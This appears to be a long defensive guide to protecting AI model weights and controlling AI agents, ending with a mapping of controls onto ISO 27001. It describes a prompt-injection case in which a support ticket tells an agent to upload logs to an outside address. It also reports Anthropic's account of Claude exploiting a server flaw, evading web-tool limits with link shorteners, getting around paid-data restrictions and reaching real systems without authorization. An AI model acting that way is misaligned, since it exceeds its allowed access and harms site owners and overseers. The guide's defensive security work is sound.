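Experiments often run overnight, after the researcher has gone home. The training job has its own identity, so it can continue when the agent's token expires. The agent needs only renewable permission to check on the job and start the next one within the same budget. Requiring the researcher to reconfirm the task every 24 hours would keep forgotten agents from running for weeks.

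A delegated token can still leak. Some standards tie the token to a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key. An agent that runs on a laptop may also find other credentials, such as the researcher's saved passwords. NIST's specialists suggest running local agents in a tightly controlled container, and the company should keep the researcher's own credentials out of that container.

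### When the agent follows someone else's instructions

A token limits what an agent can reach but not what it does within those limits. Errico and colleagues give the example of a customer support ticket containing instructions for the agent to collect all the logs it can find and upload them to an outside address. The agent may treat this text as part of its task and follow it using only rights it legitimately holds.

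This theft is possible when an agent can read private data, reads text that outsiders can write, and can send information out. The company can prevent it by removing any one of these conditions. A research agent needs private code and is more useful if it can read public papers, so sending information out is usually the easiest to give up. If an agent needs all three, the company can split the work between two agents. One reads outside text and has no access to private data, and the other receives only a short result from the first in a fixed format, such as a number or a choice from a list.

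Errico and two co-authors recommend authenticating each user, granting narrow rights, running tools in isolated environments and keeping a private list of approved tool servers. All three are employed by companies that sell security or compliance products, but the recommendations don't require any particular product.

### Approvals and logs

When agents ask a person before every sensitive step, people may start approving requests without reading them. If each of the company's 76 researchers received 50 requests a day, there would be 3,800 in total. At 20 seconds each, the researchers would spend a combined 21 hours a day clicking "allow". NIST's specialists compare the problem to attacks in which a thief keeps sending a victim login prompts until the victim accepts one out of habit.

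A better method is for the researcher to approve the agent's plan once for each task. The researcher sees which data the agent will read, which jobs it will start and how much computing it will use, and software then holds the agent to those limits. At four tasks a day per researcher, the company would have 304 approvals a day instead of 3,800. It can still require separate approval for actions that would be hard to undo.

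| Agent's action | How the company decides |
|---|---|
| Read assigned code and run tests in an isolated environment | Automatically |
| Read an assigned dataset and start jobs within a budget | The researcher approves the plan once |
| Merge code that a training run or model server will use | A second person reviews the change |
| Delete checkpoints or change access rules | The agent may propose it, but an administrator must do it |
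| Read the final weights or manage encryption keys | Never allowed |

Agents can still study the model under the limits in the last row. They can send reviewed tests to the evaluation service and get the results back, as the human evaluators do.

The log should name the agent, the person it is working for, the task and the model version. For example, the storage system might record that agent 9, working for a named researcher on task 204, read dataset 7 at 3:10 a.m. The system that carries out the action, not the agent, has to write this entry. The agent's explanation of its purpose may help an investigator, but it is model-generated text and doesn't prove why the agent acted.

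### NIST's advice is still a draft

NIST's January 2026 draft outline on predictive AI explicitly applies least privilege to AI agents as well as to people and services. NIST expects the access rights of people, and of agents acting for them, to change over a model's life. A company should therefore withdraw an agent's access to training data when training ends, even if the agent stays in use. The outline is short, though, and organizations need only "consider" its advice on separate identities. NIST plans separate guidance on agents as part of its wider project on AI controls.

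NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security systems, has explored the subject further, but mostly by asking questions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on identifying agents, granting them rights, linking them to the people they act for, logging their actions and tracking the data they use. It lists SPIFFE and OAuth among the standards to try, and agents that develop and deploy software as one possible use case. The project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

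Several of their questions have no accepted answer yet, including how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need, whether its identity should last for one task or longer, and how to judge the sensitivity of information it has combined from several sources. At the example company, an agent may read ten experiment reports that are harmless separately and produce a summary that reveals the company's best training method. Checking the agent's token for each file separately would not catch this.

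The center took comments on the paper from February to April 2026. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). It has since published a summary of them and still invites feedback on a rolling basis through the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The center plans to produce a practice guide with tested examples. Until it does, a company can use the existing standards for identity and delegation, but it must decide for itself what its agents may do.

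### Permissions on other people's websites

Everything so far assumes that the company controls the systems its agents reach, which isn't the case on the open web. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes four kinds of action that its model Claude took during tests and internal work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

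Claude's permissions let it do things it was not supposed to do. Ordinary web access makes this likely, because the same connection that lets an agent read a page usually lets it submit a form. A shortened link can also take the agent to a blocked page if the filter checks only the address the agent enters.

Telling an agent about a limit does not enforce it. In incidents Anthropic reported in July, Claude gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic now advises testers to check the configuration before every evaluation and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the former wording is still a clear instruction if the connection works.

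*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. This measure is blunt, but it works even when nobody has predicted what the agent might try. However, a test that uses saved pages cannot fully measure how an agent behaves on the live web.

The example company can do the same for its evaluations and give its research agents a saved collection of papers and software manuals. If an agent needs live pages, a proxy can limit it to a short list of sites, check the final destination of every link and block form submissions. The list has to be short because some badly designed sites carry out an action when a visitor just opens a link. If a task requires a form, the researcher can fill it in.

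## Limiting the theft of weights after an account is compromised

A proxy that limits where an AI agent can send data also limits where an intruder can send it. The example company needs a similar barrier around its weights, because an attacker may eventually get past its logins and approvals. Suppose an attacker takes over an administrator's account during an approved repair and gains a root shell on a machine in the cluster. To steal the weights, the attacker still has to run a program that can read them, get them in decrypted form and move a terabyte out of the data center, and the company can make each step harder.

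### What belongs inside a weight enclave

An enclave protects the weights best when it contains little else. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* puts training, fine-tuning, answering requests and research on the model's internals inside, because all of these need direct access to the weights. It puts experiments run by AI models outside, along with less sensitive models. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the outbound limit must leave on an encrypted drive. The standard acknowledges that these restrictions may rule out training one model across several sites.

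At SL3 the example company should set up two enclaves on isolated networks, though they don't need to be in separate buildings. The first holds the checkpoints, the training machines, the evaluation and release services, and the environment where 12 researchers may run their own code on the model. The second holds only the model servers and the released version. The first enclave can have a much lower limit on outgoing data, because it sends out only test results and the answers that staff request from unreleased models, while the second has to send answers to the public all day. A new version moves from the first to the second a few times a month, over a link that the release service opens only for an approved transfer.

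Machines in an enclave run only programs that the build system has signed after review and testing, so an attacker cannot simply install a tool to copy the weights. On an ordinary server, though, someone with root access can switch off the signature check. The SL5 document therefore calls for AI chips that verify signatures themselves, even when an attacker controls the host machine.

An attacker can also misuse approved programs. Python runs whatever script it receives, so the signing rule has to cover scripts too. The SL5 paper describes a subtler version, in which an attacker combines several approved operations on a chip into a sequence that leaks data. Firmware could enforce an approved order of operations, or developers could merge operations into larger blocks and verify that the blocks don't leak data. It is still unclear whether either method is practical for everyday training and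 research.

Signing also slows research, because even a one-line change has to wait for review. SL3 doesn't require the SL5 ban on interactive coding, so the 12 researchers can keep working interactively in their restricted environment, with a limit on outgoing data, but nobody should work interactively on the model servers.

### Containers are a weak wall

Many clusters keep jobs apart by running them in containers, but containers on one machine share its operating system, so a flaw in the shared software can let a job escape its container. The security company Wiz disclosed one such flaw in September 2024 and another in July 2025, both in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. Either flaw could let a malicious container image take over the machine that ran it and access the data of other jobs there. NVIDIA patched both.

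The company should install such patches quickly, but it can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported. It should therefore never rely on a container to separate the weights from code it doesn't trust. The reinforcement learning containers that run model-written code should run on separate machines outside the enclave. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container because it has its own operating system, although hypervisors have flaws too.

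### Encryption and who holds the keys

Encryption at rest protects stored files, so a thief who copies a storage bucket or steals a disk cannot read the data. Encryption in transit protects data moving between machines. In a training cluster, it should also cover the fast links between GPUs, which constantly carry pieces of the model.

For large files, companies normally use envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key, which never leaves the key service, encrypts the data key. The encrypted data key can then be stored next to the file. A program that needs the weights sends the encrypted data key to the service, which checks its access rules, decrypts the key and logs the request. The service handles only a few dozen bytes each time instead of a terabyte.

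The company should use separate encryption keys for each checkpoint to limit what one stolen key unlocks. Destroying a checkpoint's keys also makes every encrypted copy of it unreadable, including forgotten ones.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service:

| Location | Who could decrypt the weights | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | The provider, or anyone who controls the company's cloud administrator account | Few, since the provider has built it |
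| A server that the company controls | Whoever controls that server | Building it securely and protecting its connection to the cluster |
| Inside the protected memory that runs the model | Nobody outside that memory, if the hardware works as intended | Building it, and preserving the key when the machine restarts |

The provider's service is the most convenient, but a thief with the cloud administrator account could edit one policy to let themselves decrypt everything. RAND effectively requires the third location at SL4 and SL5. At SL3, the example company can run its own key service and put the four key custodians in charge of it, so that a thief can't change the rules with a stolen administrator account alone. It is safer to buy a tested product for this service than to write one.

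The custodians can also keep the keys for archived checkpoints offline until someone needs them. Keys for the public model have to stay available, because a server may restart at any hour.

### Releasing a key only to an approved machine

Ordinary encryption doesn't stop the attacker with the root shell if the machine has already decrypted the weights into memory. Confidential computing addresses this by using the processor to wall off part of the memory, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Even the operating system and its administrators cannot read what is inside. The key service releases a key only after attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software is running:

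1. The company copies the encrypted weights to the server.
2. As the server starts, a security chip computes a hash of each piece of software that loads.
3. The program that will run the model starts inside the TEE and creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the hashes and the public key.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with its list of approved software. It also checks that the statement answers a new, single-use challenge, so an attacker can't reuse an old statement.
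6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the data key with the public key and sends it back. Only the program in the TEE can open it, decrypt the weights and pass them to the GPU.

If an attacker has altered the program so that it copies the weights, the hashes don't match and the key service doesn't release the key. Old versions with known flaws need to be removed from the approved list regularly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could otherwise start one of these versions and the key service would still give it the key.

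Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, published alongside the 2025 paper with Pattern Labs, outlines how the company might do this for its own models. A small trusted program, the loader, runs in a separate virtual machine and is the only software that handles decrypted weights. It accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and the build server has signed. The rest of the serving software stays outside that virtual machine, so engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk. Anthropic said the work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to forecast specific designs or features.

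Customers can already buy services built on the same idea. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product in which the company's models run in a confidential virtual machine and an Intel service checks the attestation.

### What confidential computing leaves open

The SL5 paper finds that today's commercial AI chips do not meet its requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment in the server's CPU, so an attacker who breaks the CPU's protection can also compromise the GPU's. The chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

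SecurityWeek reported that researchers used physical access to a server to defeat the latest Intel and AMD protections, and with them NVIDIA's GPU attestation. Intel and AMD replied that physical access is out of scope for these products. A company that rents machines therefore depends on its provider's physical security. Anthropic's design does too, and it also relies on its compute providers to keep the hypervisor secure.

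According to NVIDIA, confidential computing also doesn't help if the approved program has a flaw or writes customers' data to a log, or if an attacker has compromised the person or system that decides when to release keys. Nor does it stop the platform's operator from switching the machine off.

Protected memory also makes repairs harder, because a TEE disables the debugging tools that an engineer would use on a crash that appears only with the model loaded. The example company should accept this drawback on its public servers if its provider offers confidential computing. Ten administrators can request root access to those machines, and confidential computing is the main measure that would stop any of them from reading the weights in memory. The company can delay using it for training, where crashes are frequent and the software changes daily.

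### Sending weights to other people's machines

A developer that installs its model on a customer's hardware gives up control of the building, the network and the administrators. For this case, NVIDIA publishes a design in which the model arrives encrypted and only an attested program can get the key. This lets the developer keep control of the weights while the customer keeps control of the inputs and outputs.

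OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for the same purpose in September 2026. Under its Weight Custody Manifest, the developer signs a list of conditions, and a key broker releases the key only to hardware that proves it meets them. The developer can withdraw access later. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two public clouds (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

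The public demonstration proves much less, because it runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite of 91 tests also uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing it shows that the software's logic works, but a developer still has to test the actual hardware. The standard also can't distinguish a genuine chip from an attacker who has extracted that chip's signing key.

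The example company doesn't install its model at customers' sites, and it has a good reason not to start yet. Customers have unlimited physical access to their own machines, and the chip makers exclude attacks using such access from the threats their chips are designed to resist.

### How long it takes to move a terabyte

An attacker who gets past all of this still has to send the weights out. The time this takes is the size of the file divided by the rate at which data can leave:

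time = size / rate

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying one takes 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second and 93 days at 1 megabit per second. A thief may compress the weights first, so the table also uses RAND's cautious assumption that copying a tenth of the full size is enough.

| Outbound rate | Full 1 terabyte | Compressed to 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
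| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| Text of 1 million tokens per second | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| Text of 10,000 tokens per second | 289 days | 29 days |
| 50 gigabytes per year (RAND's SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |

The company can't set the limit below its legitimate traffic, which *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) identifies as the main difficulty. At about 4 bytes per token, staff who draw 10,000 tokens a second from an internal model need 40 kilobytes a second. A thief who used all of that bandwidth would need 289 days to send the full weights. A public service producing 1 million tokens a second sends that much data in 2.9 days, so a limit loose enough for its customers would barely delay a thief. RAND's SL4 allowance equals about 400 tokens a second, enough for a small research team but not for a popular product.

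The limit has to apply to the enclave as a whole. If the company allowed each of 100 servers 1 megabit per second, an attacker who controlled all of them could send the terabyte in 22 hours. Hardware should enforce the limit, because an attacker with administrator rights could raise one set in software. A thief might send data slowly enough to avoid any alarm for months, so the company should track the total sent since the model was trained as well as the current rate.

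Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave its systems, among more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic described the limits as more experimental than the other controls. It expected to lower them over time until a thief could hardly finish before someone noticed, and saw them as preparation for possibly moving the weights to a network with no outside connection. It did not publish the rates, so outsiders can't calculate how long stealing its models' weights would take. Anthropic said that setting the limits had already forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

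### Sending fewer bytes

The less legitimate traffic the company sends out, the lower it can set the upload limit. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, by Ryan Greenblatt, first posted in February 2024, has the fullest set of ideas for reducing this traffic. Prompts never need to leave the enclave, because the customer already has them. Intermediate reasoning can usually stay inside too, and when the model writes several drafts, only the chosen one has to leave.

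The remaining text compresses well with a second, weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. A copy of this model runs on each side of the boundary and predicts the strong model's next token. The enclave then sends only enough information to correct the predictions, so predictable words take almost no bandwidth. Greenblatt's optimistic guess was 0.1 bits per token, compared with 32 bits for uncompressed text. At 0.1 bits per token, a link just fast enough for 1 million tokens a second would take two and a half years to carry a terabyte.

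Greenblatt also suggests regularly rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, such as reordering its neurons. If a thief copied the model piece by piece, pieces taken on different days then wouldn't fit together.

Greenblatt, who disclaims any expertise in security, gave the whole approach about a 25 percent chance of cheaply ensuring that thieves would have to physically break into the data center, and about a 60 percent chance of at least being a useful line of defense. The biggest uncertainty was how much text a model produces over its lifetime compared with its size, which AI companies know but outsiders don't. The example company can measure this for its own model in an afternoon and should do so before investing in compression.

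### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An attacker who controls a model server can hide stolen data in the model's answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. A compromised server could instead choose tokens in a pattern that encodes the data, and the text would still read normally.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a way to detect stolen weights hidden in a model's output. The company fixes the seed from which the server must generate its random numbers, and a separate trusted server repeats the calculation. If the first server is honest, the tokens should nearly always match. Small rounding differences between machines cause some honest mismatches, so a thief can still hide a little data. For a 30-billion-parameter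 model, the check cut the amount a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of what the output could otherwise carry. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model through about a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. Checking a finished answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

The company still needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method rates as dangerous. It raised false alarms on nearly every honest run of 250 answers and completely missed an attacker who didn't know the seed. Their method instead adds up evidence across answers. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent, as long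 as traffic stays similar to the honest traffic used to set it up. On all four models tested, it caught the attacker without the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers.

An attacker who knew the seed did better, and on one model leaked about 0.03 bits per token without being caught in 250 answers. At that rate, even a service producing 1 million tokens a second would need about eight years to leak a terabyte. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key, however, would take only about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers.

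A key that small passes through any practical bandwidth limit, and a thief who already has the encrypted weights needs nothing else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept storing encrypted weights under weaker protection than the TEE, for example in ordinary cloud storage. This is reasonable only if the key is safe. The example company should therefore keep its encrypted weights behind the outbound limit too, so that a thief can't copy the file at full speed and steal the key later. It should also protect the seed as carefully as a key.

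### Planning for weaker cryptography

A thief can also store encrypted weights until someone finds a way to decrypt them, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a later break-in at the key service, a mathematical advance, greater computing power or a quantum computer could make decryption possible. In August 2024, NIST published its first post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

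Weights are normally encrypted with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The post-quantum standards replace the common public-key methods that computers use to agree on keys and to sign certificates, programs and attestation statements. A large quantum computer could break those methods, but it would weaken AES with 256-bit keys far less.

The company should first list every place where it uses public-key cryptography. Connections that carry weights or keys should switch to post-quantum algorithms first, because a thief can record that traffic today and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. Signatures can switch afterward because forging one doesn't expose old traffic, but a forged signature could let malicious software into an enclave or cause the key service to release a key.

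Manufacturers build attestation keys into their chips, and customers can't replace those keys. The company should therefore ask when the manufacturer will support post-quantum attestation before it signs a multi-year hardware contract. Re-encrypting the stored weights doesn't protect copies that a thief already has, so the company should also delete old encrypted backups it no longer needs before they can be stolen. A five-year-old model may be of little use to a rival, but it would still be dangerous if it could help someone build weapons.

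### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. In a campaign made public in February 2026, three AI laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with a leading model. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they totaled 64 gigabytes of text, which a service producing 1 million tokens a second would send in about four and a half hours.

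The controls around the weights don't detect distillation. The server is returning the model's real answers, so rechecking them finds nothing wrong, and the traffic is what the bandwidth limit has to allow. The SL5 document lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect for this reason, but the network it describes has no outside connections and so no public customers. An intruder with access to an internal model could distill it in the same way, or use it without copying it.

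The useful defenses against distillation apply to customer accounts. The company can verify who its customers are, cap how much each may use, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and withhold the model's intermediate reasoning, which is valuable training material. These measures make copying slower and more expensive but can't prevent it, because a distiller's questions may look the same as a legitimate customer's. A distiller still gets less than someone who steals the weights, because a distilled model learns mainly the skills that the questions covered. Training it also takes computing power and usually an existing model to start from.

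## Mapping ISO 27001 onto AI infrastructure, control by control

Customers and regulators will ask how the example company's design for protecting its weights fits a standard they recognize, usually ISO 27001. None of the standard's controls mentions model weights, so the company has to work out what each one means on a training cluster.

### What the standard requires

The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), has two parts. Clauses 4 to 10 cover how to run an information security management system, and a company must meet all of them to claim conformity. Annex A lists 93 controls, and a company may exclude any of them if it can justify doing so.

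The company first decides what the management system will cover and documents this as the scope. It must consider where its work depends on other organizations. A sensible scope for the example company would be the training, storage, evaluation and serving of its models, including both weight enclaves, the key service, the build pipeline and staff laptops. The scope would also include the company's contract with its cloud provider, but not the provider's buildings.

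The company then does a risk assessment. It decides how much risk it will accept, then identifies what could harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its information. It names an owner for each risk, estimates likelihood and consequences, and compares the result with its own criteria. The standard allows any method that gives consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated.

In risk treatment, the company determines which controls it needs and then compares its list with Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed any. Starting from Annex A instead makes it easy to overlook a risk that no listed control addresses. The company then writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, the reason for including each one, whether each is in place, and the reason for excluding any of Annex A's 93 controls. The risk owners must then approve the treatment plan and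 accept the remaining risk.

Finally, the company must run internal audits at planned intervals to check whether the management system meets the standard and the company's own rules, and whether it works in practice. The auditors have to be impartial, so the four key custodians cannot audit the key service. A company of 200 people may need to hire an outside auditor.

### How Annex A relates to ISO 27002

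Most Annex A controls are a single sentence. Control 8.2, for example, requires only that a company restrict and manage the allocation and use of privileged access rights. ISO 27002 lists the same 93 controls under the same numbers, and adds each one's purpose and advice on how to implement it. For 8.2, it makes twelve recommendations, including expiry dates and logging. India has adopted ISO 27002 unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022).

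The wording also differs. Annex A uses "shall", as Dispel's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Controls* shows, while ISO 27002 uses "should". An auditor can therefore fault a company for failing to restrict privileged access, but not for ignoring one of the twelve recommendations, unless the company has written that recommendation into its own policy.

The 2022 edition has 93 controls (37 organizational, 8 people, 14 physical and 34 technological), down from 114 in the 2013 edition. According to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, the 2022 edition added 11 controls and merged 56 old ones into 24. The additions include controls for cloud services, information deletion, data leakage prevention and monitoring, all of which matter for model weights.

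### How to build the mapping

The company can build its mapping in five steps. Here they are for a copy of the weights left behind after an evaluation:

1. Start from a risk. Someone steals a copy of the final weights that an evaluator left on a test machine.
2. Choose the controls that would reduce it. These include 5.9 (inventory), 8.10 (deletion) and 5.10 (acceptable use), under which ISO 27002 recommends protecting temporary copies as well as the original.
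3. Write down what each control means for this asset. For 8.10, the evaluation service deletes local weights when a test ends, and a weekly scan looks for any it missed.
4. Name the evidence. The deletion log and the last three months of scan reports would do. A written deletion policy would not be enough, because it shows only what the company intended.
5. Record what remains uncovered. The scan cannot see a machine that is switched off, and it may miss a copy in an unfamiliar file format.

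If the company had started from the control's title, "Information deletion", it could have written that it deletes information it no longer needs and overlooked test machines. Starting from the risk also provides something to measure against in the fifth step.

### The controls that matter most for access

The two tables below apply this method to 19 controls. The last column gives a weakness that a company could have while still meeting the control, because the control does not require the company to fix it or the guidance in ISO 27002 does not address it.

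**Organizational and people controls**

| Control | General requirement | Meaning for weights, jobs and clusters | Acceptable evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 Segregation of duties | Give conflicting duties to different people | Different people handle training, release, keys and logs | Group lists; a test in which one engineer tries to release a model alone and fails | Planning for collusion is only advice |
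| 5.9 Inventory | List information and related assets, with owners | Include every checkpoint, quantized version, dataset and key | Inventory compared with the storage bill and latest scan | No set method for finding unlisted copies |
| 5.12 Classification | Classify information by its security needs | Put final weights and late checkpoints in the top class | Storage labels that the access rules enforce | No class based on what a model can do |
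| 5.15 Access control | Set rules for physical and logical access | Keep an access matrix for people, services and agents, including access through jobs | Matrix compared with live permissions | No cap on how many people have access |
| 5.16 Identity management | Manage identities from creation to removal | Give each training run, server and agent its own identity | Live identities matched to running jobs and payroll | No rule for agents acting on a person's behalf |
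| 5.17 Authentication information | Control how people receive and handle passwords and keys | Keep permanent keys out of code and notebooks | Results of searches for exposed keys; age of the oldest key | Advice is mostly about passwords |
| 5.18 Access rights | Grant, review, change and remove rights according to policy | Review the 22 people who may request the weights every three months | Review records that show removals | No fixed review interval |
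| 5.23 Cloud services | Manage the choice, use and ending of cloud services | Agree who can reach the host machines and who deletes data at the end | Contract, provider's audit report, list of accepted risks | The customer may be unable to negotiate or inspect |
| 6.1 Screening | Check people before hiring and again later, in proportion to risk | Check the 34 people in sensitive roles thoroughly | Dated record that each check took place | No specific check for recruitment by a foreign state |

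**Technological controls**

| Control | General requirement | Meaning for weights, jobs and clusters | Acceptable evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 Privileged access rights | Restrict and manage privileged rights | Grant root access for one repair, for two hours | Grants matched to tickets and recordings | No maximum duration |
| 8.3 Information access restriction | Restrict access according to policy | Nobody has standing access to the weights | An ordinary account tries to read them and fails | No separate rule for running code on the weights |
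| 8.4 Access to source code | Manage access to code, tools and libraries | Protect training code, server code and deployment scripts | Branch rules; sample of changes with their reviewers | Advice accepts broad read access |
| 8.5 Secure authentication | Match login strength to the sensitivity of the information | Hardware keys for administrators, short-lived certificates for jobs | Login settings; an attempt with a weaker method fails | Codes sent by text message may pass |
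| 8.12 Data leakage prevention | Apply measures to systems that handle sensitive information | Limit the data that can leave each enclave | A dummy file triggers the limit | Nothing on data hidden in model answers |
| 8.15 Logging | Produce, store, protect and analyze logs | Record every weight read, key release and privileged grant | One request traced from start to finish | No minimum retention period |
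| 8.16 Monitoring | Watch for unusual behavior and respond | Alert on a second weight read without a restart | Alert and response time from a staged test | Normal training transfers can look like theft |
| 8.22 Segregation of networks | Separate groups of users, services and systems | Keep the two enclaves apart, and model-written code outside both | A connection attempt from an office laptop fails | Separation by software alone may pass |
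| 8.24 Cryptography | Set and apply rules for encryption and keys | Use separate keys for each checkpoint, held by the custodians | Key service settings and log | Advice covers stored and transmitted data, not weights in memory |
| 8.31 Separate environments | Separate development, testing and production | Keep training, evaluation and public serving apart | An attempt to deploy an unapproved version fails | Advice treats production as the place to protect |

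A settings page shows only how someone configured a system, so the evidence column includes several failed attempts, which show what the system does.

### Where the usual reading misleads

The last row, control 8.31, is easy to misapply at an AI developer. ISO 27002 describes the control's purpose as protecting production from development and testing, and advises against copying sensitive information into development systems unless they have equivalent controls. This suits a bank, whose customer records are in production, but an AI developer creates its weights in the development environment, along with the optimizer state and every unreleased version. A company that followed the usual reading would protect its training cluster less than its public servers. The example company should give the training cluster at least as much protection.

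Control 8.4 has a similar problem. The ISO 27002 guidance mainly restricts who can change source code and allows most of the company to read it. An AI developer's training code contains its methods, so the example company should keep the code for its few most valuable methods in a separate repository.

For control 8.34, ISO 27002 recommends giving auditors read-only access and having an experienced administrator run the test for them only where read-only access isn't available. Read access is enough to steal model weights, so an administrator should normally run audit tests on the weight store.

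The sample classification scheme under 5.12 measures harm to the organization, from none to a threat to its survival. A stolen model that helped someone build a weapon might do little harm to its developer but great harm to other people. A company can count that harm too, since ISO 27002's definition of sensitive information mentions national security and public safety. The example company should add a public-harm test to its scheme, because the classification affects how strictly it applies many of the other controls.

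ISO 27002 also recommends separate approval and independent oversight for machine identities. The example company can't do this for each short-lived container, but two key custodians already approve the rules software follows to create those identities, and someone else can check a sample of the resulting identities. ISO 27002 similarly acknowledges that listing every short-lived virtual machine in an inventory may not be feasible.

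### Control 8.2 at the example company

The risk is that an attacker takes over an administrator's account and copies the final weights. Suppose the company will accept at most a 1 percent chance of this a year. If one account is enough to reach the weights, the estimate from the earlier calculation is 9.6 percent, so the company has to treat the risk.

If the administrators' risks are independent, requiring a second administrator's approval brings the estimate under 1 percent only if approvers accept no more than about one malicious request in 16. The company should therefore include simulated malicious requests in its risk treatment plan to test the approvers. If they refused 47 of these in a row, the company could be about 95 percent confident that they met this target, provided the tests resembled real attacks. Running 47 tests at one a week would take most of a year.

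ISO 27001 doesn't require calculations like these, and a scale of high, medium and low would also be acceptable. Numbers are more useful here because they show how much depends on careful approvers.

The next table compares the company's practice with all twelve recommendations in ISO 27002.

| ISO 27002 recommends | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Identify who needs privileged rights on each system | Lists 10 administrators and 12 researchers for the weights, and the custodians for keys and logs |
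| Grant rights as needed, for each event | Links each administrator's request to a repair ticket |
| Keep an approval process and a record of all privileges | Has the system choose another administrator to approve, and stores the decision |
| Set rules for expiry | Ends administrators' access after two hours |
| Make people aware when they are using privileged rights | Gives administrators a second laptop for this work |
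| Consider stronger login or a repeated login | Requires the hardware key again at each request |
| Review privileged users regularly and after reorganizations | Reviews the list every three months and after any reorganization |
| Avoid generic accounts such as "root" | Issues a certificate in the administrator's name before opening a root shell |
| Grant temporary access instead of permanent access | Gives nobody standing access to the weights |
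| Log all privileged access | Records sessions through the gateway |
| Give each person a separate privileged identity | Allows a shared credential only for emergencies |
| Use privileged identities only for administration | Blocks email and web browsing on the second laptop |

Two of these can cause trouble in an audit. The company uses root shells, so it has to show that the gateway links every root command to a named person. ISO 27002 also uses "break glass" for ordinary temporary access, but the company uses it only for emergency accounts. The company should define the term in its policy so that an auditor doesn't mistake 25 routine grants a week for 25 emergencies.

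The company could follow all twelve and still not have the approval that the risk calculation depends on. In ISO 27002, control 8.2 recommends an approval process, and control 5.3 gives requesting and approving access as an example of duties that may need to be separated. Neither control requires software to block each session until a second person agrees. The company adds that requirement based on its own risk assessment.

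Its entry in the Statement of Applicability could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | 8.2 Privileged access rights |
| Included? | Yes |
| Reason | Risk 7: an attacker uses an administrator's account to copy the final weights |
| Status | In place for the cluster and weight store; partly in place for network switches, which accept only passwords |
| How the company applies it | Approval by a second administrator, two-hour limit, recorded session, review every three months |
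| Evidence | Grant records, session recordings, results of test requests |
| Not covered | Two administrators working together; an attacker who takes over an approved session |
| Risk owner | Chief technology officer |

The standard requires much less. As The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022 8.2* explains, the company has to record whether it includes the control, why, and whether the control is in place. The entry "8.2, included, needed to control administrator access, implemented" would satisfy that, but would tell a customer almost nothing about how well the company protects its weights. The last four rows, which are the useful ones, are optional.

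The Statement of Applicability can also include controls from outside Annex A, because ISO 27001 allows companies to design their own or take them from any source, as the certification body DQS also notes. The example company could add a control, C1, that limits the training enclave's outbound traffic to 40 kilobytes a second. Annex A sets no such limit, but once C1 is in the statement, an auditor can check whether the company complies with it.

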